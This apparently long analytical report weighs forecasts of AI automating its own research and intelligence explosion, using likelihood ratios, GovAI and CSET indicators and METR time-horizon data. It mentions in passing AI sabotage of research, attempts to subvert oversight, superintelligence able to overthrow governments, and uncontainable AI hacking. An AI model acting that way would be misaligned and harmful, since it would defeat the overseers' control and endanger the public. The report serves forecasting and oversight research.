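# Leading indicators of an intelligence-amplification-first AI trajectory

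## What the amplification-first forecast says and what its rivals say

The amplification-first forecast is that artificial intelligence will become superhuman at AI research before it becomes superhuman at other work that confers power, such as hacking, persuasion, military strategy or running a company. Its proponents expect the research skill to then speed up the arrival of the others, perhaps by years. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first smarter-than-human machine would bring on an "intelligence explosion". For decades nobody could test the idea, because machines did next to no AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies now use their best models to build better ones, and OpenAI has announced the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

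### Two claims in one forecast

The forecast combines two claims. The ordering claim is that AI becomes superhuman at research early, before it does at other power-relevant skills. The amplification claim is that this research skill then speeds up the arrival of everything else. The podcaster Patel makes both claims in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. On this view, automated research will then produce so much progress in a single year that AI matches the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

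Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose that in 2027 a company has a model that picks better experiments than anyone on its staff, but each experiment still takes a week on ten thousand chips and the company has no chips to spare. The staff were already picking fairly good experiments, so the model speeds up research only slightly. In this case the ordering claim is true but the amplification claim is false. Now suppose instead that AI becomes superhuman at hacking in 2027 and at AI research only in 2029, after which progress in every field runs five times as fast. The amplification claim is then true despite the ordering claim being false, and anyone who relied on research skill as the early warning would have been warned about hacking two years too late.

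The amplification claim also depends on two assumptions of its own, and critics have challenged both. Skill at research tasks has to speed up AI research as a whole, and faster AI research has to produce skill in other fields.

### The feedback loop

The forecast rests on a feedback loop. A company trains a model, and its staff give the model some of their work, such as writing the code for an experiment, finding out why a training job crashed, or producing practice material for later models. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, one company employee said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, far more than he could have made alone. The experiments show which changes to data, architecture or training method give a better model for the same amount of computation. The company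 puts those changes into its next model, which does the same work better and can take on tasks its predecessor could not do, so the next round needs less human labour.

The number of AI researchers matters as well as their quality. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that a company can run many copies of an AI researcher in parallel, around the clock, for as long as it has the computing power. If the software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more copies. But the improvements left after each round of research tend to be harder to find, so the loop speeds up only if research effort grows faster than that difficulty.

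Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how far the company has automated its own AI development. Until 2023, people wrote all the code. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. The end point would be an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company said that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable.

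### The stages of AI research

AI may be superhuman at one part of research and poor at another. Chan and colleagues divide the process into four stages:

- choosing ideas: coming up with research questions and deciding which to pursue
- designing experiments: writing and debugging the code, and generating or collecting the data
- running experiments: spreading the work over many machines and watching for failures
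- analysing results: working out what happened and what to try next

Most coding belongs to the design stage, so the share of a company's code that AI writes measures only part of one stage, even if it gets close to 100%. Toner and colleagues divide the same work into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They knew of no benchmark for the top two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since made a much more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task scored from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

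The ordering claim is most open to challenge over whether AI can choose what to work on. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about goals. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, regards this as the central obstacle. 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* recounts a conversation in which Millidge argued that, for the loop to run on its own, an AI has to propose goals, pursue them, judge the results and propose new goals, and keep doing this for a long time without going off course.

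Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel replies with an example from mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without showing much ability to come up with deep questions of its own. Patel argues that mathematicians care about the questions, whereas AI companies mostly care whether a recipe works. But the comparison makes AI research look easier to automate than it is, because a computer can check a finished proof step by step, while a training recipe that looks good in a small test may disappoint in a large and expensive run.

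### The three rivals

The four labels are this report's own, and the people who hold these views mostly use other names. The forecasts differ on the two claims.

| Forecast | Does research skill come first? | Does it then speed up the rest? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification-first | Yes | Yes, a great deal |
| Broad-advance | No, skills improve together | Only modestly |
| Bottleneck | AI does most of the research | No, some other input runs short |
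| Other-capability-first | No, hacking or persuasion gets there sooner | Possibly, but too late to matter most |

The most detailed case for amplification-first comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have its automated researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an outside evaluation group, judged that Anthropic's progress was running at about twice its historical rate. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, is slightly less sure. He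 gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Ege Erdil, the clearest proponent of the broad-advance forecast, argues for it with Matthew Barnett in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argue that automating ordinary labour adds more to economic growth than automating research does. Their strongest argument is that a researcher's job takes much more than abstract reasoning, so an AI able to do all of it could also do most other jobs, and would have taken over many of them earlier. Erdil and Barnett went through 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and guessed that reasoning alone would suffice for six. The example carries less weight for AI research, since an AI researcher handles no tissue samples or toxic chemicals and works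 almost entirely at a computer. But AI research still involves long projects, coordination with colleagues and awkward software, much like other office jobs.

People who hold the bottleneck forecast accept that AI will do most of the research but doubt that this will speed up progress much. They can appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can go. If AI does 90% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 10% goes at its old speed, the whole project goes about nine times faster, and speeding up the 90% further can never make it more than ten times faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, data, and computing power (for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training) as possible bottlenecks. Computing power is the favourite candidate, although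 Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), got opposite answers from two models that differed in whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

The futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reaches a similar conclusion in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), accepting that self-improvement is real but denying that it leads to a fast takeoff. Both wrote before METR's assessment came out, but a doubled pace does not refute them, because a loop can speed up progress considerably and still be too weak to sustain itself. The margin may be shrinking, however, as the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, according to *What if automating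 AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

The other-capability-first forecast has no prominent advocate, but it is easy to argue for. Some dangerous skills get quick, clear feedback. An attempt to break into a computer usually succeeds or fails within minutes, while it may take months to learn whether a decision about research direction was right. Training should therefore improve hacking sooner than research judgement. Anthropic's own figures fit this pattern. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, the company's model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, while its models still lagged behind people in choosing research goals. However, finding vulnerabilities does not amount to a decisive advantage, and defenders can use the same model to repair them.

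### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's June 2026 report presents the company's version of this dispute as three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls and today's capabilities spread through the economy. The trend might stall because adding computing power and data does not produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. This future is close to the bottleneck forecast, but it also includes large economic change, as the broad-advance forecast does, even if the models improve no further.

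In another future, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thought this was the most likely path and had already run into Amdahl's law on it, as human review became the new constraint once Claude was writing most of the code. The remaining future is full recursive self-improvement, in which computing power sets the pace and people mostly oversee and verify. Anthropic expects the skills of such systems to transfer to the rest of science, so this future includes the whole amplification claim. Even then, the company adds, it would take decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use, and elections would still be held on the dates set by a constitution.

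Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, which has not bent. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a curve that later flattens can look the same beforehand. Anthropic also sells the systems it describes, and Toner and colleagues warn that AI firms have reasons to release information that supports a story investors like. The company's admission about code review goes against such a story, so it deserves more trust.

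### What experts could not settle

Toner and colleagues based their account on a closed day-and-a-half workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. Researchers from leading AI companies met forecasters, officials, academics and people from civil society. Companies were already using AI to speed up AI research, and most participants thought the practice would grow. Participants also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that this possibility warranted preparation.

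Participants disagreed about what would happen next. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced systems or slower progress and an early plateau, and they often talked past one another because they pictured automation differently. Some pictured AI as a multiplier that adds 20% to research productivity, then multiplies it by 10, then by 100, as each improvement helps to remove the next obstacle. In this picture, progress could also peter out even as automation continues, if each round of research yields too little to fuel the next. Others had Amdahl's law in mind and pictured some activities never being automated. Another picture was an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may move very fast with humans still at the centre of it.

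Participants also disagreed about whether an AI good enough to automate AI research would be good at most other things. Some found it self-evident that it would be. Others expected it to need costly data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the physical world, before it could do much outside AI research. If the second group is right, a company could automate its own laboratory and still wait years for large effects elsewhere.

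New data changed few minds in either camp because each could explain away unwelcome results. In 2025 models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Sceptics took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress blamed poor software tools, which they thought would soon improve. When AI took over more research tasks, the optimists saw momentum. Sceptics replied that these tasks were the easiest to specify and grade, so quick progress on them only meant reaching the harder tasks, where progress would stall, sooner. Nobody could tell whether a bottleneck didn't exist or just hadn't slowed progress yet. The evidence was also thin, since outsiders depended on what companies chose to publish. METR has since had far better access to one company, Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

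### What each forecast predicts for 2027 and 2028

If amplification-first is right, a leading company should soon reach what Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call an Automated Coder, the point at which it would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher would follow in 2027. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Outside observers would see AI pull ahead on tests of research skill some months before it did on other tests. The pace of progress would also keep rising past twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic's safety policy uses that doubling, with AI as the plausible cause, as a marker for the start of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research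 right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The bottleneck forecast shares the first half of this picture. 张 reports that Millidge and two other researchers all found a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years quite credible, and someone who expects bottlenecks could agree. The forecasts differ on how fast the models would improve. Under the bottleneck forecast, yearly improvement would stay near its trend, or speed up briefly and fall back, while researchers with AI assistants waited for chips.

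On the broad-advance forecast, skill at office work, games and physical tasks should rise roughly in step with skill at research, and waves of job automation should be obvious to the public before AI transforms science. Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compared expectations in a November 2026 conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and robots will fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil puts the chance of a software-driven explosion over the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

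Evidence for an other-capability-first trajectory would come more from events than from trends. An AI system would run a hacking campaign that defenders could not contain, or shift opinion on a larger scale than any human operation has, while people at the company that built it still chose which experiments to run.

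## When an observation favours one forecast over another

An observation favours one forecast over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. If it is equally probable under every forecast, it gives no reason to prefer any of them, however striking it is. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a guide for intelligence analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. The guide recommends taking one piece of evidence at a time and asking how probable it would be if each hypothesis were true.

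### Likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

A likelihood is the probability of an observation if a given forecast is true. Dividing the likelihood under one forecast by the likelihood under another gives the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, while a ratio of 3 triples the odds of one forecast against the other. Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into updated probabilities:

P(forecast | observation) = P(observation | forecast) × P(forecast) ÷ P(observation)

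The vertical bar means "given". P(forecast) is the probability someone gave the forecast before the observation, and P(observation) is the probability of the observation averaged over all the forecasts, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* points out that P(observation) is usually hard to estimate. It cancels out when we compare two forecasts, so their new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

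The following example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. It leaves out the other-capability-first forecast and gives each of the remaining three a probability of one third. It then applies each observation separately to these starting probabilities.

| | Amplification-first | Broad-advance | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of "AI writes most of a lab's code" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
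| Probability of the forecast afterwards | 35% | 31% | 35% |
| Likelihood of "capability growth doubles while training compute grows as before" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability of the forecast afterwards | 67% | 22% | 11% |

Because the three forecasts start out equally probable, each one's new probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of the three likelihoods. For the coding observation the likelihoods sum to 2.6, so a forecast with a likelihood of 0.9 ends up at 35%. Almost everyone expected AI to write most of the code, so seeing it happen barely changes the probabilities. A doubling of capability growth is less probable under every forecast, but it is six times as probable under amplification-first as under the bottleneck forecast.

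The absence of a doubling would also be evidence. Its likelihoods are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, which would lower amplification-first to 19% and raise the bottleneck forecast to 43%. Analysts tend to neglect evidence from things that didn't happen because they focus on what people report.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. Someone who began with 90% on the bottleneck forecast and 5% on each of the others would still give the bottleneck forecast 69% after seeing growth double. Their probability for amplification-first would rise substantially, from 5% to 23%, but they would still think it unlikely.

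*Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, a forum post from January 2026, grades real candidate indicators in a similar way. In a software-only takeoff, AI improves AI software faster and faster until it reaches superintelligence. The post treats large productivity gains from AI coders as weak evidence for this, because research taste is likely to be the main constraint once coding is automatic. It would be stronger evidence if a company with fewer chips than its rivals made up for the shortage with more talented staff. The strongest of the three would be progress that keeps accelerating after chip supplies approach their limits.

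People may also disagree about the likelihoods themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, what a hypothesis predicts depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as how a measuring instrument works. In the dispute over models that struggled with a mouse and keyboard, for example, the two camps disagreed about what the test measured. Forecasters who write down their likelihoods before seeing the results find it harder to explain those results away.

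### Evidence with a shared cause

A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent observations. Suppose that longer tasks, higher test scores and more AI-written code are each twice as probable under amplification-first as under the bottleneck forecast. Multiplying gives a combined ratio of 8 to 1, which turns an even chance into 89%. But a single better model could produce all three. If it did, anyone who had seen the longer tasks should have expected the other two whichever forecast was true. The combined ratio would then be close to 2 to 1, and the even chance would become only 67%.

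We can multiply the probabilities of several observations under a forecast only if, assuming that forecast is true, one observation makes the others no more or less probable. Separate laboratory experiments usually meet this condition, but indicators of AI progress rarely do, because they come from the same few companies and often from the same AI model. It is safer to estimate how probable each new observation was under each forecast, given everything already known.

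### Early signs and changes of pace

A leading indicator changes before the outcome of interest, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same quantity can lag one outcome and lead another. For example, the share of code that AI writes lags behind AI's skill at coding, because staff need time to adopt new tools, but it may still rise before research as a whole speeds up.

Toner and colleagues regard benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, as possible leading indicators, because AI must be able to do a task before anyone can rely on it. Information about how companies use AI tends to arrive later, but it describes real work. Benchmark scores are often harder to interpret because they show only that AI might be able to do such work.

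*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* asks companies for different data depending on the purpose. To judge beforehand whether an explosion is likely, outsiders would need to know how much progress is held back by limits on computing power and data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs. They would also need to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. To detect the onset, they would track AI's share of research contributions and the pace of progress, though by then there may be little time left to respond.

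Under every forecast, AI will be more capable in 2028 than it is today, so the pace of progress is better evidence for choosing between forecasts than the level of capability. A quantity that doubles every 4.5 months has a constant growth rate, even though it looks explosive on an ordinary chart. The amplification claim implies that each doubling takes less time than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that, if AI research were fully automated and nothing else held it back, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. A doubling of 4.5 months would be followed by one of 3.4 months and then one of 2.6. This acceleration would be hard to spot early on, since the first two doublings would take about eight months instead of nine.

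### GovAI's fourteen metrics

The most systematic list of indicators comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. They sorted the metrics into four groups by data collection method. The table also separates the metrics that concern only oversight, meaning people's ability to understand and control the research.

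| Group | Automation and the pace of progress | Oversight only |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Scores on AI research tasks; comparisons of AI, human and mixed teams; gains in compute efficiency | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Survey-based | Staff views on AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | None |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time | Defects in AI-produced work; attempts by AI to subvert research |
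| Organisational | Researcher headcount and performance; distribution of computing power; computing power's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | None |

Ten of the 14 metrics are relevant to the forecasts, but most of those ten measure how much of the research AI does or could do. They help little in choosing between the amplification-first and bottleneck forecasts, because both expect AI to do most of the research. Only compute efficiency, the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, tracks the pace of progress directly. None of the 14 compares AI's skill at research with its skill at hacking or office work, so they cannot test the ordering claim on their own. GovAI designed them for other purposes, including finding out whether human oversight was keeping up.

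The survey on high-stakes decisions may be the most useful of the neglected indicators. Whenever a company launched a large training run or divided computing power between teams, it would ask staff what part AI had played, such as drafting a memo or making a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. A steady shift towards such recommendations would suggest that AI was learning to choose what to work on, which is the most disputed part of the ordering claim. But the answers would be subjective, and researchers might play down AI's role to protect their reputations.

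Time-tracking software would give less subjective evidence. It would classify the activity on researchers' screens and show whether they were moving from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and checking its output. But a change in the company's priorities could also shift how researchers spend their time, and the software would miss thinking done away from the screen.

### The last bottleneck

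Chan and colleagues warn that automation and progress may not rise together. AI could take over nearly every research task while progress remained limited by one task that only people could do, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would show extensive automation but little acceleration. If AI later learned to do that task, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

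Amdahl's law shows how large this effect could be. Suppose AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster than people do. When it does half the work, the whole process runs about twice as fast. At 95% it runs about 17 times as fast, and at 100% it runs a hundred times as fast. The last five percentage points multiply the speed by about six, but they look like a small change on a chart of AI's share of the work.

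This makes a high level of automation with a steady pace ambiguous. The bottleneck forecast predicts this combination, but it could also come shortly before the acceleration that amplification-first predicts. A commenter on *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* argued that if AI reaches some level of skill and no takeoff follows, we learn only that this level was not enough, and the next one might be. The objection is reasonable, but repeatedly reaching new levels without a takeoff should still lower the probability of one.

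It would help to know whether experiments are held up by a shortage of chips or by the need for a person to choose which ones to run. If the choice is what holds them up, a modest gain in research taste could matter enormously.

### CSET's list

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) workshop produced a list that also has 14 indicators. Toner and colleagues group them by what they measure:

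- broad abilities: finishing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals or hard-to-measure success, and learning new facts and skills on the fly
- benchmarks for AI research, one for each of the four levels from engineering up to strategy and leadership
- signs inside companies, including spending, hiring, the size of the tasks people hand to AI, and the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one

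Much of this overlaps with GovAI's framework. CSET's main addition is the broad abilities, which AI probably needs both to automate research and to have large effects elsewhere, so they help in judging whether research skill will carry over to other fields. The amplification-first and broad-advance forecasts both predict that these abilities will improve, so telling the forecasts apart depends on which fields improve first. GovAI gives more detail on how to collect each metric and whether companies would be willing to share it.

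Toner and colleagues marked three indicators as especially valuable and especially feasible to collect: the length of tasks AI can finish, measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. Good data on the highest levels of research, strategy and leadership, might appear only shortly before full automation, so they suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from each level to the next. They also suggest estimating the fraction of research improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author, which comes closer to measuring intellectual contribution than counting lines of code.

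*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, identifies the lack of real-time warning indicators as a gap. It proposes combining measures of the work AI does, such as the number and duration of experiments its agents run, with measures of how fast AI is progressing overall. The combination is more useful than either measure alone because the meaning of rising automation depends on the pace of progress. If that pace stays steady, rising automation favours the bottleneck forecast, subject to the warning about the last bottleneck. It favours amplification-first if progress also speeds up.

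### How indicators mislead

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to its apparent ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. Their saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's statistical uncertainty. The index approaches 1 as the scores converge. If those scores were 95% and 93% on a 400-question test, the index would be about 0.93, which they class as very high. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the benchmarks did this.

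A saturated benchmark can make progress appear to have hit a bottleneck, and it can hide which skill is ahead. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 saturated all of Anthropic's tests of hacking skill, so those tests could no longer measure its improvement. In a summary of their work, they add that even the tasks behind METR's time horizons can run out, despite a design meant to prevent this.

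Selective reporting is harder to detect. A company can leave out weak results to impress customers, or understate automation if it fears government intervention. Even without such motives, choosing which results to publish can create a bias. If a company tracks 20 independent measures, and each has a 10% chance of jumping in an ordinary year, there is an 88% chance that at least one will jump, and the company can publish that one. The relevant probability is therefore that the company would have something impressive to publish, which may be nearly certain under every forecast.

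A confounding cause is something else that could have moved the indicator. The most likely one is computing power, because companies have been adding chips while also automating research, and either could speed up progress. This is why the observation in the worked example included the condition that training compute grew as before, and why acceleration during a chip shortage would be strong evidence that automation was contributing.

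Finally, an indicator may stop being a good measure once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A company that trains its models on tasks resembling a research benchmark may raise the score more than it improves the research. A manager who rewards staff for using AI may raise AI's share of the code without getting more done.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. This works only if the metrics have different weaknesses. An order from management to use AI everywhere could raise both the share of AI-written code and the productivity gains that staff report in a survey, but it would not improve a model's score on a test that outsiders keep secret.

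## How long a task AI can finish, compared across domains

The ordering claim compares AI's skill at research with its skill at other work, so testing it requires a unit that applies to both. METR uses human working time. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If AI had a horizon of ten hours in programming and ten minutes in bookkeeping, it would clearly be better at programming. Benchmark scores don't allow this comparison, because 70% on a coding test and 70% on a bookkeeping test may reflect very different levels of skill.

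### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 were self-contained software tasks lasting a minute to 30 hours. The other seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each.

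The researchers first timed people who had, on average, about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Their more than 800 attempts at the tasks took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is two hours. The researchers had no usable times for 21 tasks, so they estimated those lengths themselves.

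Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the results. Where the score was a number, the researchers chose a threshold near human performance and counted anything above it as a success. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve for each model. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from nearly 100% success on very short tasks down to nearly zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

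Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability is 50%. METR found an average β of roughly 0.6. At β = 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 77% chance of success on a 30-minute task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% time horizon is about 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, so a model that sometimes completes a long task may still be unreliable on much shorter ones.

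METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. People often misread the horizon as the time an AI system can work unattended. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once. Tasks of similar length vary in how reliably AI completes them, so a 50% success rate does not mean an even chance on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and gave mixed results on the rest.

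### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days) between 2019 and early 2025. It rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3. The newest models were above the trend line, which suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised test suite, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks, and the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time now depended heavily on the starting year:

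| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. Growth was still faster after 2023 on both task suites. In June 2026, Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months.

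These are some of METR's estimates on the newer suite. The intervals show the range within which METR is 95% confident.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
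| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The move from seven-month to four-month doublings is weak evidence for the amplification claim, because it could be a single change from one steady rate to another rather than continuing acceleration. The change also began in 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January revision, predicted that growth of about ten times a year would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The post attributed the faster progress to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning from a small base, which they could not keep doing at the same rate for long.

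### Where the test suite runs out

METR's suite can no longer test that prediction. Estimating a model's horizon requires both tasks it can do and tasks it cannot, and the suite has too few tasks that the strongest models cannot do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated by February. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR has since corrected a calculation error and now estimates about 12 hours.

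Mythos Preview could finish even longer tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, and in September 2026 it still had no estimates for several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. With these tasks, METR can therefore tell that a model is beyond about 16 hours, but not how far beyond, or whether the doubling time has changed since the spring. The amplification-first forecast predicts a change in pace during this period.

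In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also warned against taking the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally. The uncertainty interval around that figure reached down to the estimate for the previous model.

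Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000. Four attempts, about the usual number per task, would cost $32,000. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to attempt such a task. METR has timed people on only five of its 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and already relies on estimates for the rest.

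In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new round of METR tests relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that called for judgement than on coding.

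### How far to trust the numbers

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any one model's horizon. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon rises together and the growth rate stays about the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with realistic uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were off by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons could rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they should and could distort the growth rate as well.

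The same proportional increase in task length may also require more ability at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount each time the human time for a task doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The length of task AI could finish rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. That increase covers most of the range where difficulty hardly rises, so some of the rapid growth of those years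 may have required little extra ability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, extends the objection, arguing that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale. If that is right, a bend in the line could come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of progress. This is a serious problem for inferring an intelligence explosion from the chart, but less of one for comparing dates, such as whether AI could do day-long research tasks before day-long office tasks.

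### Time horizons outside software

The broadest comparison so far is METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR ran almost no new tests for it. Instead it took nine existing benchmarks, found or estimated how long their tasks take people, and worked out which time horizon would produce each model's published score. Where a benchmark reported only an overall score, METR assumed the same β of 0.6 that it had found on its own tasks. The results describe the best models of early 2025:

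| Domain | Typical material | 50% time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | METR's own tasks; competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Mathematics | School competition problems | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
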